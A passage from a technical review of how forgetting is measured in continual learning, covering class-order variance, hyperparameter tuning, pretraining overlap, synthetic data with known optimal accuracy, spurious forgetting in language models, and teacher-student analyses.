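EDGE's advantage is greater on full-sized benchmarks. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, L2P scored 58.5% with EDGE's hard order and 72.3% with its easy one. Lai and colleagues then trained L2P on 600 random orders. Only six scored lower than the hard order, and none scored higher than the easy one. Finding such extremes by random sampling would have taken a hundred or more training runs.

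The standard deviation of EDGE's results is less useful, because two of the three orders are extreme by design. With a middle score of about 65%, the three results for L2P would have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Scores from the 600 random orders spanned less than 15 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.4 points if they are roughly normal. Reporting EDGE's lowest and highest scores as a range would be better.

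The spread is usually smaller when there are more classes. On all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, EDGE's lowest and highest scores were between 0.4 and 8.0 points apart, depending on the method. This may be because two random groups of ten classes resemble each other more than two random pairs do. But three seeds can still be misleading with 100 classes. TagFex, a method that expands its features for new tasks, scored between 62.2% and 62.7% with the three seeds, and between 60.8% and 68.8% with EDGE.

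EDGE also depends on informative class names, and names such as "moderate" and "severe" barely describe what a medical image looks like. On a set of skin lesions, the rank correlation between name similarity and image similarity was only 0.28. It rose to 0.65 when a language model expanded each name into a short visual description.

### Tuning

Every method has settings that the experimenter must choose, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the strength of any protection for old classes. Researchers usually train on the whole sequence of tasks many times with different settings, then report the best result on that same sequence. Some even choose the settings that score best on the test items.

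A company adding intents to its message classifier can't do this. It would need the data for all future intents before learning the first ones, and with that data it could use joint training instead. The practice also makes a method look better than it would perform on a new sequence.

Cha and Cho propose evaluating methods in two phases. In the first, they try 30 random combinations of settings on one dataset, running each with five class orders. They keep the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy. In the second, they apply these settings unchanged to a different dataset with the same number of tasks and classes per task, and average the results over five class orders. They ran more than 8,000 experiments in this way on nine methods that train from scratch and six that start from a pretrained network.

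The table shows percentage results for five of the methods that train from scratch, on the two sets of 100 ImageNet classes, each split into ten tasks. FOSTER and MEMO are the newest of the five.

| Method | Average incremental accuracy, tuning classes | Average incremental accuracy, new classes | Final accuracy, tuning classes | Final accuracy, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA | 69.5 | 72.9 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
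| PODNet | 68.7 | 71.8 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DER | 72.9 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.2 |
| FOSTER | 72.0 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| MEMO | 71.3 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 61.9 |

FOSTER's average incremental accuracy was 2.5 points higher than WA's on the classes used for tuning but 4.5 points lower on the new classes. MEMO went from 1.7 points above WA to 1.6 points below it. DER's lead over FOSTER widened from about one point to nearly nine, though DER's network grows with every task.

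Cha and Cho conclude that the newest methods are significantly worse than older ones such as WA, but final accuracy supports a milder conclusion. FOSTER and MEMO still finished ahead of WA on the new classes, by 1.6 and 2.1 points, although both leads had shrunk by about a third or more. A third recent method, BEEF, failed to train at all with some random seeds, but it finished within a point of DER in the version that starts with 50 classes.

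The table alone can't show whether the settings failed to transfer or the newer methods suited the second set of classes less well. The experiments on pretrained networks separate these explanations better, because they test the same classes with settings tuned on different data. On half of the ImageNet-R classes, EASE, a recent method, scored 78.3% with settings tuned on the other half and 63.4% with settings tuned on photographs of birds. RanPAC scored 80.7% and 80.4% in the same two tests. So EASE trailed RanPAC by 2.4 or 17 points, depending on the data used for tuning.

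With settings tuned on ImageNet-R, RanPAC averaged 38.5% on 20 tasks from ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The standard deviation over the five class orders was 31 points, so RanPAC must have worked on some orders and failed almost completely on others.

Tuning can also make an old method look much better. On the first set of ImageNet classes, BiC's final accuracy was 39.6% with its original settings and 54.2% with those Cha and Cho found. If researchers tune their own method but run competing methods with their original settings, readers could easily mistake a difference of this size for progress.

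Another option is to choose the settings during the sequence, using only the current task's data. For each task in their survey, Masana and colleagues first fine-tuned the network to find out how well it could learn the new classes. They then started with strong protection for the old classes and weakened it until the network learned the new ones nearly that well. A company could do the same. Cha and Cho object that this method takes extra training and adds settings of its own, such as how close the network must come to the fine-tuning result. Their protocol avoids these extra settings, but it assumes that the experimenter can predict the number and size of future tasks.

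The measured forgetting depends on what the tuning was meant to improve, whichever procedure the tester uses. Tuning only for low average forgetting can produce a classifier that remembers the earlier classes but learns the new ones less well.

### Pretraining

A network trained from scratch learns about each class only from the benchmark. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on thousands of photographs of lions and tigers. When these appear as "new" classes in CIFAR-100, the network mostly has to attach labels to features it already has. In ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, all 200 classes in each come from ImageNet. With such overlap, a benchmark tests whether a classifier can add labels without confusing them, which is easier than learning new features while keeping the old ones. Masana and colleagues left pretrained networks out of their survey for this reason.

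Overlap can help even when the classes themselves are new. Jiang and colleagues observed that classes absent from pretraining still tend to form clusters in a pretrained network's features. A simple classifier can use this without training the network at all. It stores the average features of each class and assigns an item to the class with the nearest average:

p_c = the mean of f(x) over the training examples of class c

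answer = the class c with the smallest distance between f(x) and p_c

Learning a new class adds one average and leaves the others unchanged. Accuracy on old classes can still fall, but only because the classifier has more classes to choose from.

Methods built on pretrained networks often start from something like this, so their forgetting scores should be close together. Much of their accuracy comes from features that later training changes little or not at all, so a method has less to lose or protect. Lai and colleagues tested methods on full-sized benchmarks and found that their final accuracies were close together. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among six methods in each group, in percent, averaged over the three usual seeds.

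| Benchmark | Methods with a pretrained network | Methods trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5 to 91.0 | 14.3 to 62.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 71.3 to 77.3 | 7.6 to 34.2 |
| CUB (birds) | 67.3 to 89.5 | 10.6 to 47.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the pretrained methods are within eight points of each other, while those trained from scratch are spread over 48. If the methods in each group shared one joint-training reference, their forgetting gaps would have the same ranges. The two groups contain different methods, though, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the difference. Elastic weight consolidation also widens the from-scratch range considerably. Without it, that range would be 24 points on CIFAR-100 and 15 on the birds, where it would be narrower than the pretrained methods' range. Perhaps telling 200 bird species apart requires details that pretraining doesn't fully supply, leaving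 more for each method to learn.

The small probe gains that Kim and colleagues measured, described earlier, are more direct evidence that language models have little to forget. The overlap with pretraining data could be even closer for the customer messages, because CLINC150 has been public since 2019 and newer models may have been pretrained on some of its messages.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee a stable result. L2P and Hide-Prompt both start from pretrained networks, but their scores on six classes varied by about 20 points with the class order. A newer method may also add little to the pretrained features, or make them less useful. When Cha and Cho tuned on ImageNet-R and tested on the birds split into ten tasks, EASE scored 74.0%, while Adam-Adapter, an older and simpler method based on class averages, scored 85.9%. Running the nearest-average classifier on the untouched pretrained network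 is the same kind of check as running a probe before training.

### What a report needs to state

Two papers can test the same method on what appears to be the same benchmark and get very different results. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with no stored images, elastic weight consolidation finished at 13.1% in Masana and colleagues' tests and at 30.9% in Xu and Krawczyk's. Their results for Learning without Forgetting were much closer, at 30.2% and 31.9%. One possible cause of such differences is the type of network. When Masana and colleagues compared four methods on an ImageNet subset, BiC was best on three of the five network types they tried and iCaRL on the other two.

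To make a forgetting figure interpretable, a report should state:

- **Classes and tasks:** which classes it used, how many tasks there were, and how many classes were in each, especially the first.
- **Class orders:** how many it tested, how it chose them, and the lowest and highest results as well as the mean.
- **Old examples:** how many the method stored at each stage and how it selected them, or how it generated them.
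- **Network:** its type, its starting weights, the pretraining data if there was any, and the accuracy of a simple classifier on its features before the first task.
- **Settings:** their values, how many combinations the experimenter tried, on which data, and whether rival methods got the same treatment.
- **Measurement:** the formula, the reference accuracy, when the tests took place, and which classes the classifier could choose from.

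## How does synthetic data with known answers separate the causes?

Even a complete benchmark report lacks the accuracy of the best possible classifier on the classes where accuracy dropped, which would help to explain the drop. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that calculating this figure requires full knowledge of the distribution the data come from, which almost nobody has for real items. With synthetic data, the experimenter knows the distribution because a program (the generator) produces every item by a rule the experimenter wrote.

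### What a generator provides

A generator chooses the class first and then produces an item from it, so the label is correct by construction. This rules out annotation errors, which may account for some of the apparent loss on an old class in a collected dataset, where a correct answer is scored as wrong if the label is wrong. Even with correct labels, a classifier can't always work out the class, since two classes can produce the same item.

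The best possible accuracy shows how much accuracy must fall when classes are added, which the corrections for chance described earlier could not show.

With synthetic data, an experimenter can also change one factor and keep the rest fixed. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), a study of how language models learn, used generated data because in natural text one can measure when a model learns each word, but can hardly change the underlying mix of difficulty without changing other things too. For images, Hess, Mundt and colleagues (2021) built a simulated drive through an endless city, with separate settings for the weather, the lighting and the presence of whole classes such as trees, described in *A Procedural World Generation Framework for Systematic Evaluation of Continual Learning*. A simpler generator, from *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*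 (Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues, 2023), draws as many new shapes as the user wants and records each one's true size, position and orientation. Such tools let an experimenter test whether forgetting depends on, for example, the number of tasks or how similar they are.

Even with generated data, it takes care to change only one factor at a time. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, note that splitting the same data into more tasks changes both how similar the tasks are and how much the data change within each task. They also reviewed existing benchmarks and found none that separated the pattern of change (sudden or gradual) from the pattern of exposure (in blocks or mixed) on the same data.

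Generated facts can also be new to the network, which rules out pretraining as an explanation for good results. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They started from a network with random weights and used different people in each task, so they knew when each fact first appeared in training. The invented people would also have been new to a pretrained language model, but it would already have been trained on the words used to describe them.

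Finally, a generator can produce as many new test items as the tester wants, which reduces noise. The customer-message dataset has 30 test messages per intent, so a measured accuracy of 90% on one intent has a standard error of about 5.5 points. With 10,000 generated messages, it would be 0.3 points. New items also make it easier to keep test material out of training. Overlap between test and training material is a common fault in collected data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a collection of time series, and found 41 whose test set wasn't independent of the training set. In one, 37% of the test series were exact copies of training series.

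### A worked example with four clusters

Suppose there are four classes of points on a plane, with these centers:

- **Task 1:** upper left (−1, 1) and upper right (1, 1).
- **Task 2:** lower left (−1, −1) and lower right (1, −1).

The generator creates each data point by adding a random error to each coordinate of its class's center. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The result is four round clusters that overlap a good deal. All classes are equally common.

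For two such classes, Theisen and colleagues give an exact formula, which amounts to

best possible accuracy = Φ(d / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the centers, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In task 1, d is 2 and σ is 1, so the best possible accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%. The ideal classifier simply answers "right" when the first coordinate is positive and "left" when it is negative.

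There is no such formula for more than two classes in general, but this square is an easy case. The ideal classifier uses the first coordinate to choose between left and right and the second to choose between upper and lower. Each choice is correct 84.1% of the time, and the two are independent, so the best possible accuracy with four classes is

0.841 × 0.841 = 0.708, or 70.8%

An ideal learner that forgets nothing therefore drops 13.3 points on the two old classes when the new ones arrive.

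This unavoidable drop is larger when the clusters overlap more. Accuracy would fall from 97.7% to 95.5% if σ were 0.5, and from 69.1% to 47.8% if σ were 2.

#### Three learners that still know the old classes

Now compare the ideal learner with two worse ones. All three still tell left from right as well as possible.

One of the worse learners can't tell upper from lower, so it guesses. It gets the first choice right 84.1% of the time and the second 50%, so its accuracy on the old classes is 42.1%. Training in stages could easily produce such a learner, because the two classes within each task are at the same height and neither task requires the second coordinate. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues illustrate the same problem with colored shapes. Color is enough to separate the classes within each task, but the network also needs shape to separate all four.

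The other classifier always predicts a new class. It labels a point from the upper left as "lower left" or "lower right", so it scores 0% on the old classes.

By the usual formula, forgetting is 13.3 points for the ideal learner, 42.1 for the one that guesses the height, and 84.1 for the one that always names a new class. But if the tester says that a point belongs to task 1 and ignores the scores of the two lower classes, each learner only has to choose between left and right. All three choose correctly 84.1% of the time, so none of them has lost what it learned in task 1.

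A learner that had lost the features for telling left from right would score 50% on this test. If it could still tell upper from lower, it would score 42.1% on the old classes when choosing among all four classes, the same score as the learner that guesses the height.

Final average accuracy can't separate these failures, because it is 42.1% for each of the three learners: the one that always names a new class, the one that guesses the height and the one that guesses left or right.

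### Matching scores to causes

Supplying the task is informative because class-incremental classification combines two problems. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, write the probability that a classifier gives to a class as

P(class) = P(task) × P(class, given the task)

When the tester supplies the task, only the second factor matters. The derivation assumes that classes never overlap. These clusters do overlap, but the product still holds for any predicted probabilities as long as each class belongs to one task. Accuracies don't generally multiply this way, but they do here because the two coordinates are independent.

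The table gives the percentage scores that each failure would produce in the four-cluster test. In the last two score columns, the classifier chooses only between the two old classes.

| What the learner does | Old classes, four options | New classes, four options | Old classes, task supplied | Old classes, new probe | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies as well as possible | 70.8 | 70.8 | 84.1 | 84.1 | More classes to choose from, no forgetting |
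| Tells left from right, guesses upper or lower | 42.1 | 42.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | Task confusion |
| Favors the new classes somewhat | 42.1 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 | Mild task-recency bias |
| Always names a new class | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | Severe task-recency bias |
| Tells upper from lower, guesses left or right | 42.1 | 42.1 | 50 | 84.1 | Loss in the head |
| Tells upper from lower, guesses left or right | 42.1 | 42.1 | 50 | 50 | Loss in the features |

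The third row shows why the tester also needs the score on the new classes. Suppose a learner follows the ideal rule but adds a bonus b to the log-probability of each of the two lower classes. This moves the boundary between upper and lower from a height of 0 to a height of b/2. With a bonus of 2, the boundary runs through the centers of the old clusters, so the learner calls half of the old points "lower" and gets 42.1% of them right. A learner that guesses the height gets the same score on the old points, but the biased learner gets 82.2% on the new classes. Subtracting the bonus would restore the biased learner's score on the old classes to 70.8%, whereas no such correction would help a learner that doesn't use the height.

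The table can't distinguish every cause. Masana and colleagues list drift in the network's weights and drift in its activations (the values it computes from an input) as separate causes of forgetting, but either could produce the last row. A learner that guesses the height might also lack the feature or have it and not use it. A probe trained on all four classes would distinguish these two cases, because it would reach 70.8% if the features recorded the height and 42.1% if they didn't.

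Real learners usually have several faults at once, and the same arithmetic gives a rough division between them. Suppose a learner scores 30% on the old classes, and 70% when the tester supplies the task. Its accuracy has fallen 54.1 points from 84.1%:

- The harder question accounts for 13.3 points, the drop from 84.1% to 70.8%.
- Worse discrimination between the two old classes accounts for 11.9 points. A learner with 70% accuracy on left and right and ideal accuracy on upper and lower would score 0.70 × 0.841, or 58.9%.
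- Errors between upper and lower account for the remaining 28.9 points. The score on the new classes would help to show whether they come from task confusion or recency bias.

This division assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, which may not be true of a trained network.

The best possible accuracy also assumes a learner that knows the generator's rule exactly. Theisen and colleagues warn that a model trained on limited data may have little chance of reaching it. The tester should therefore also train a joint classifier on the same number of points. If the joint classifier reached 68%, for example, limited data or imperfect training would explain 2.8 points of any gap between the staged classifier's accuracy and 70.8%, and learning in stages would explain the rest.

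This layout is good for detecting task confusion and recency bias, but it probably won't cause much loss in the features. Task 2 needs the same distinction between left and right as task 1, so training on it keeps that feature in use. The experimenter could put the feature at risk by adding a third coordinate and separating the two new classes along that instead. The best possible accuracy would no longer be a simple product, but Theisen and colleagues describe an efficient way to compute it numerically when all the clusters have the same shape.

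They also prove that a reversible transformation of the items doesn't change the best possible accuracy. An experimenter can therefore bend and stretch the plane until no straight line separates the clusters well. The network then has to learn useful features, but the best possible accuracies are still 84.1% and 70.8%.

### From points to text

The same design works for customer messages. Suppose that each customer wants to block or order either a card or a checkbook. Task 1 contains the two intents about cards, and task 2 the two about checkbooks. The generator puts an action word and an object word into a template such as "I'd like to ___ a ___ today". To make the classes overlap, it replaces the action word with the other action word in 10% of messages, and independently does the same with the object word.

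The best possible accuracy is then 90% with the first two intents and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, with all four. A learner that can distinguish the action words but guesses between cards and checkbooks would score 45%, or 90% if it is given the task. The action word corresponds to left and right, and the object word to upper and lower.

All the intents share one vocabulary and one set of templates, so no word appears in only one class. An experimenter can make the test harder by having the class depend on word order. For example, "move money from savings to checking" and "move money from checking to savings" could belong to different classes. A classifier that only counts words would do no better than chance on that pair.

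A grammar can produce more varied structure. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified grammar with four symbols. The generator starts with one symbol, which serves as the class, and replaces it with a pair of symbols drawn from a table of probabilities. It then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on. After four rounds the sequence has 16 symbols, and the classifier has to predict the starting symbol from it.

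In the full version, each pair can have come from only one parent symbol, so one can trace the sequence back to its starting symbol, and the best possible accuracy is 100%. A setting removes the links between distant parts of the sequence while leaving the probability of each symbol at each position unchanged. The starting symbol is then ambiguous and the best possible accuracy falls below 100%, but belief propagation, a standard algorithm, still computes it exactly. Garnier-Brun and colleagues didn't study learning in stages, but an experimenter could add more starting symbols, introduce them in groups, and use the setting to test whether a learner loses long-range patterns more easily than local ones.

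#### Wrong labels at a known rate

Real training data contain labeling mistakes, and an experimenter can deliberately add such mistakes to see how much they contribute to a loss. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares three kinds of artificial mistake with the mistakes made by language models and by expert-written rules. Symmetric noise makes every wrong class equally likely, asymmetric noise confuses particular pairs of classes, and instance-dependent noise makes the chance of a mistake depend on the item.

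Symmetric noise is the easiest to interpret. If 10% of the training labels in each task are switched to the other class in that task, the most likely label for each message stays the same. The ideal rule therefore doesn't change, and the best possible accuracy on correctly labeled test messages is still 81%. If a learner does worse than it did with clean labels, the cause is how it responds to the wrong labels. The test labels should stay clean, because even a perfect classifier would appear to get 10% of its answers wrong if 10% of the test labels were wrong.

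#### Separate templates for training and testing

A learner can memorize templates instead of learning what the messages mean. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a dataset of generated questions that was split at random, so questions from the same template appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers then kept some templates for testing only, but they had to use rules to reconstruct each question's template because nobody had recorded it. A generator can avoid this step by saving the template's number with each item.

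The number of test templates also limits how precise a result can be. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing the structure of forms, has 7,000 documents made from 70 templates and reserves 11 of them for testing. The test set has 1,100 documents, but each template makes up 9% of it, and one subject area's share differs by 26.5 percentage points between the training and test sets. In a forgetting test with only 11 held-out templates, one awkwardly worded template could noticeably change the result, however many messages the generator produced from it.

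It is best to test on both familiar and held-out templates after every stage. If accuracy on the old intents falls only for the held-out templates, the learner has probably kept the phrasings it memorized but lost some of its ability to handle new ones.

### Cues that give the answer away

A generator can easily make the classes too easy to separate. If the two lower clusters in the worked example were ten units below the upper ones, any learner that used the height could tell the tasks apart almost perfectly. The best possible accuracy would then be 84.1% with four classes, the same as with two. A good score would be weak evidence that the learner can handle tasks that resemble each other.

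In text, the same thing happens if each task has its own templates. If a word such as "kindly" appears only in task 1, the learner can use it to identify a message's task, which makes the class-incremental test more like a task-incremental one. The learner can also lose the meaning of an old intent and still recognize its template.

Some cues are hard to foresee. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) studied logic problems whose answers follow from stated rules, and found that the number of rules in a problem helps to predict its answer. This correlation follows from how logical deduction works, so it isn't specific to one dataset. There are so many possible cues of this kind, alone and in combination, that identifying them all is infeasible, according to the paper.

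A tester can still check for obvious leaks by training simple classifiers on a message's length, template number or word counts. For the card and checkbook messages, classifiers trained on length or template number should score at chance, and one trained on word counts should score no more than 81%. A higher score means the generator is leaking information.

A score above the calculated ceiling is also a warning that the classifier may be using an unintended cue. In *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) generated images from two groups, with a pair of spots whose intensity ranged from 1 to 4 in one group and from 3 to 6 in the other. Because the ranges overlapped, the best possible accuracy from these spots alone was 83.3%. They also added another spot that differed between the groups, which the network was supposed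 to ignore. An ordinary network scored about 10.5 points above 83.3%, which it could only have done by using the extra spot. If the intensities vary independently, the best possible accuracy from both cues is 94.4%, so the network was close to the true ceiling for those images.

A low forgetting score wouldn't have revealed this. With five stages of training, two methods for preventing forgetting lost almost no accuracy on earlier stages, but their accuracy ended 28 and 29 points away from the ceiling for the intended cue. Shah and colleagues conclude that both methods had learned to rely on the extra spot instead of that cue.

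### Text written by a language model

Messages written by a language model are synthetic, but their correct labels aren't known by construction. If an experimenter asks a model for a thousand messages about blocking a card, the results read more naturally than sentences built from templates, but each label records only what the experimenter asked for. The model may write a message that fits another intent better, or one that fits two equally well. Nobody knows the exact probability of each message under each class either, so the best possible accuracy can't be calculated.

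How often the labels are wrong depends on the task. *NoiseBench* (2024) had GPT-3.5 mark the names of people, places and other entities in existing sentences, and measured a noise share of 45.6%. It also notes that language models gave good labels for simpler tasks such as judging sentiment. GPT-3.5 is very old and was labeling text, not writing it, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate of a corpus written today, but it does show that the rate has to be measured.

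Text from a language model can also be too uniform. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) found that classifiers trained on such text learned faster and were more prone to overfitting than those trained on real text, which suggests that the text lacked variety. In a forgetting test, low variety could make replay look better than it is, because a few stored messages would represent their whole class well.

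A safer approach is to let a program choose the intent and the key words, and to use the language model only to rephrase the message. A second program can then check whether the key words survived. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) made a similar check on generated tasks for AI agents. It counted the data-changing steps in each finished task, and the count matched the number requested in at least 99.6% of cases. This worked because the steps were easy to count. It is harder for a program to decide whether a rephrased message still expresses the same intent, so someone should also read a random sample. If a reader finds no wrong labels in 300 messages, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

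## What have synthetic experiments shown about the causes?

### Facts that outlast a collapse in accuracy

A language model that stops answering questions correctly may have lost the facts, or it may have lost only the ability to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues used their 200,000 invented people to find out which. They trained a language model in three stages:

1. The model read statements about 100,000 of the people. One statement gave the birthday of a Curtis Chase Emley as May 28, 1952.
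2. It learned to answer questions about the same people, such as what Emley's birth date was. The statements had already supplied the facts, so the model only had to learn how to answer.
3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people, whose facts it had never seen.

In the third stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates, or 0.24% of the 62,500 fine-tuning updates.

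The researchers ran a recovery test to see whether the model still stored the facts. They retrained a copy of the model for one pass on half of the old questions, then tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could teach the model how to answer again but couldn't supply the answers. If the facts had been lost, accuracy on the second half would have been close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 updates, and still 96% for a copy saved at the end of the third stage.

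Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning a fall in performance without a loss of the underlying knowledge. The contrast is stronger because of how they scored answers: the 10% is the share whose first token (a word or part of a word) was right, while the 96% is the share that matched in full.

A linear probe on photographs can score highly by using features the model learned from later tasks. This result avoids that weakness because the model could not have learned Emley's birthday in the third stage. Like a probe, though, the recovery test needs a lot of old data.

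#### Freezing the lower layers

Zheng and colleagues also found that the first 150 updates of the third stage moved the weights in much the same directions as learning to answer the old questions had, which suggests that these updates undid that learning. Later updates moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the layers closest to the input, so the researchers tried freezing those layers. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

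| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Replay of generated questions | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting early weight changes | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

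"Stopping early" means ending training once accuracy on the new questions passes 99%. Freezing works much better than the other methods that need no old data, but it closes only about 40% of the gap between 11% and the 96% reached in the recovery test. Replay with a fifth of the old data closes nearly 80% of it. Even with replay, the model first lost its ability to answer the old questions and then regained it, much like the stability gap in image classifiers.

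Generated replay did badly because the model wrote poor questions. Fewer than a fifth were left after the researchers removed duplicates, questions with an invalid format and questions that matched nothing in the old data. They could check the matches exactly because they had the full list of invented facts.

The effect of freezing also depends on how many layers are frozen. In an experiment on editing facts in Llama-3-8B, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

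The model in these experiments answers questions instead of classifying. It writes its answer from its whole vocabulary, so its options don't increase when new people arrive, and it has no separate row of weights for each old class that a new class could outscore. A company therefore can't use the 96% to estimate how much of its message classifier's loss is recoverable. The result does show that accuracy can fall by 90 points while nearly all the information survives. For the customer messages the damage was mostly in the head, but here the layers near the input seem to have mattered most, so repairing the head may not always be enough.

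#### Detecting spurious forgetting automatically

Running a recovery test for every old task takes a lot of computation. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes detecting spurious forgetting during training instead. The method averages the network's internal activations over a task's data and measures how far this average has moved. A move of more than 0.3 counts as true forgetting. If the move is smaller but a score for the first token of the answer has dropped below 0.7, the forgetting counts as spurious.

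Wang reports that the system identifies the type of forgetting with 86.2% to 90.6% accuracy on Qwen2.5 language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Wang's explanation is that fine-tuning mostly shapes the first three to five tokens of an answer, so a small disturbance there can ruin the rest. In the smallest model, the score was 0.85 for the first token, 0.58 for the fifth and 0.42 for the tenth.

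This is weak evidence about the cause. An average over many items can stay the same while facts about individual people are lost, and it can also change a lot without any loss, as when training only shuffles the features. The identification accuracy is meaningful only if a separate test, such as the recovery test, determines which cases are truly spurious. Wang also places the damage in the output layer and credits this view to Zheng and colleagues, although they had emphasized the bottom layers. Part of the evidence comes from the customer messages, where an intent's name is usually only a few words long, so it is unclear what a low score for the tenth token would mean.

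### Teacher and student networks

To find out why some new tasks cause more forgetting than others, an experimenter needs to control how similar the tasks are. One way is to generate the correct answers with a neural network, called the teacher, whose fixed weights the experimenter chooses. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on random inputs.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, used two teachers, one for each task. Teachers and student have the same form:

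output = the sum, over hidden units l, of v_l × g(w_l · x / √D)

Here x is a list of D random numbers. Each hidden unit computes one feature of x using its weights w_l and an S-shaped function g, and the readout weights v_l combine the features into a single number. The student keeps one set of feature weights for both tasks but has separate readout weights for each, so it always knows which task it is doing. The researchers measured

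forgetting = error on task 1 some time after the switch to task 2 − error on task 1 at the switch

In the simplest version, each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks perfectly. Task similarity, V, was the cosine similarity of the two teachers' feature weights, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Every training example was new. Any forgetting therefore had to come from the way training proceeds, not from a lack of capacity or overfitting.

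Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of V. When the teachers were identical, the student's error on the first task rose quickly after the switch but then settled at a fairly low level. When the teachers were unrelated, the error didn't change at first and then rose somewhat. The researchers derived equations for the whole course of training, and simulations with 10,000 inputs matched them closely. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had already seen the same pattern in networks trained on photographs, but had no exact model to explain it.

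#### Why the middle is worst

In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) examined the student's two units. After the first task, one unit closely matched the first teacher and the other was almost inactive. To learn the second task, the student could reuse the active unit, activate the other one, or do some of each.

Just after the switch, the busy unit moved faster when the teachers were more similar, and the idle unit became active faster when they were less similar. Reusing the busy unit did less damage to the first task when the teachers were more alike. Forgetting depends on both how much the student reuses the unit and how much harm this does. With unrelated teachers, reuse would be very harmful, but the student hardly does it. With identical teachers, the student reuses the unit with almost no harm. With teachers of intermediate similarity,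 it moves the unit a good deal, and the unit then no longer works well for the first task.

As a rough illustration, suppose the amount of reuse is V, the harm from it is 1 − V, and forgetting is their product, V(1 − V). Forgetting is then zero when V is 0 or 1 and highest when V is 0.5. The true curves aren't this simple. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

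The researchers then looked for the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A two-layer network first learned to tell two groups of pictures apart. The second task used blended pictures:

blended picture = α × (picture from task 1) + (1 − α) × (picture from another dataset)

They blended the labels in the same proportions. The second task was identical to the first when α was 1 and new when α was 0. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate values of α. To find out which units the network relied on, they switched off each unit in turn and measured how much the error rose. The network relied mainly on one or two units for the first task. In general, the more alike the tasks were, the more it relied on the same units for the second.

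This supports the first half of the explanation, that similarity encourages reuse. It is weaker evidence that reuse caused the forgetting, because the researchers didn't prevent reuse to see whether the forgetting would stop. Blending also changes the pictures and labels together, and pictures of clothing share edges and shapes even when α is 0. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in other networks the trade-off may be between groups of units instead of single units.

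#### What protection does at each level of similarity

Experiments with the student networks also suggest when different remedies work. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the unit already in use, which pushes the student toward the unused one. The more similar the tasks, the stronger the penalty had to be to have any effect. With a very strong penalty, the student learned the second task almost as if it were starting with a fresh unit, however similar the tasks were.

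Replay was far better than elastic weight consolidation when the teachers were nearly identical or nearly unrelated, but worse over a range in between. In that range, Lee and colleagues got better results on both tasks by erasing the student at the switch and training it on both from scratch than by continuing from what it had learned. This is a useful warning because replay is often the strongest method on benchmarks, but the student had only two units.

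#### Similar features and similar readouts

Two tasks can also be similar in one part of the network and different in another. For example, counting blue squares and counting red circles require different features, but the network can combine those features in the same way. In a second set of experiments with much wider networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the features separately from the similarity of how the network combines them.

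The effect of similarity depended on when forgetting was measured. Forgetting began fastest when the readouts were similar. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical. But by the end of training, forgetting was lowest when the features and readouts were both identical, because the student had recovered from its early errors. For most fixed levels of feature similarity, forgetting was worst at an intermediate level of readout similarity, and vice versa.

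Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, split similarity differently, into how far the tasks use the same inputs and how far they use the same rule. Their student has no hidden units and simply adds up weighted inputs. Each update is

change in weight i = (η/N) × (teacher's output − student's output) × input i

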